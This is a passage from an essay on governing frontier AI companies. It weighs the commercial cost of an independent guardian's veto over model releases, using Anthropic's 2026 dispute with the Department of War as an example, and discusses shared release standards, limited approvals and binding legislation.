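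Staying out of a market can cost a company more than the lost sales. In February 2026 Donald Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to allow all lawful government uses, which would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic's managers made the decision to refuse, but a guardian could provoke the same reaction by vetoing military customers. Anthropic's valuation still roughly quadrupled between February 2026 and its listing, so a company with strong demand elsewhere can survive such a dispute.

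A guardian would do less damage to the company's position if its veto applied only above a standard that the leading developers share. Suppose they all agree to hold back any model that can break into well-defended networks until outsiders have tested its safeguards, and trustees can veto only those models. A costly refusal would be less likely, because ordinary products would never reach the trustees, and the loss would be smaller, because rivals would have to hold back similar models too. If the chance of such a refusal fell from 5% to 2.5% and the resulting loss from 30% to 10%, the discount would fall from 1.5% to 0.25%. However, developers who write their own standard may set the threshold so high that none of their models reach it, and a developer that never signed could ignore it. Agreements among competitors to hold back products can also break antitrust law, so an independent body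 should write the standard.

Trustees can also approve a model with limits instead of refusing it. They might let the company sell it immediately to hospitals and security firms the company has vetted, and to the public after three months without a serious incident. The company would keep earning money and learning from its customers. The trustees could loosen the limits if a rival released an equally capable model, since holding back would then protect fewer people. But this would let the least careful developer determine how soon everyone releases, and two dangerous models can do more harm than one. The trustees should therefore loosen the limits only after an outside tester confirms that the company's own model would add little to the danger.

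A law that binds every developer would remove most of the competitive loss, because it would also stop rivals from releasing the kind of model a guardian refuses. It would also reach companies that would never accept a guardian. But legislation can take years and applies only within the country that passes it, and the dispute with the Department of War shows that a government may want fewer restraints than the company does. A guardian could restrain the company until such a law takes effect. The charter could then suspend the guardian's veto over any reserved matter that a regulator must approve under a test at least as strict. This would give managers who disliked the guardian a reason to support the law.
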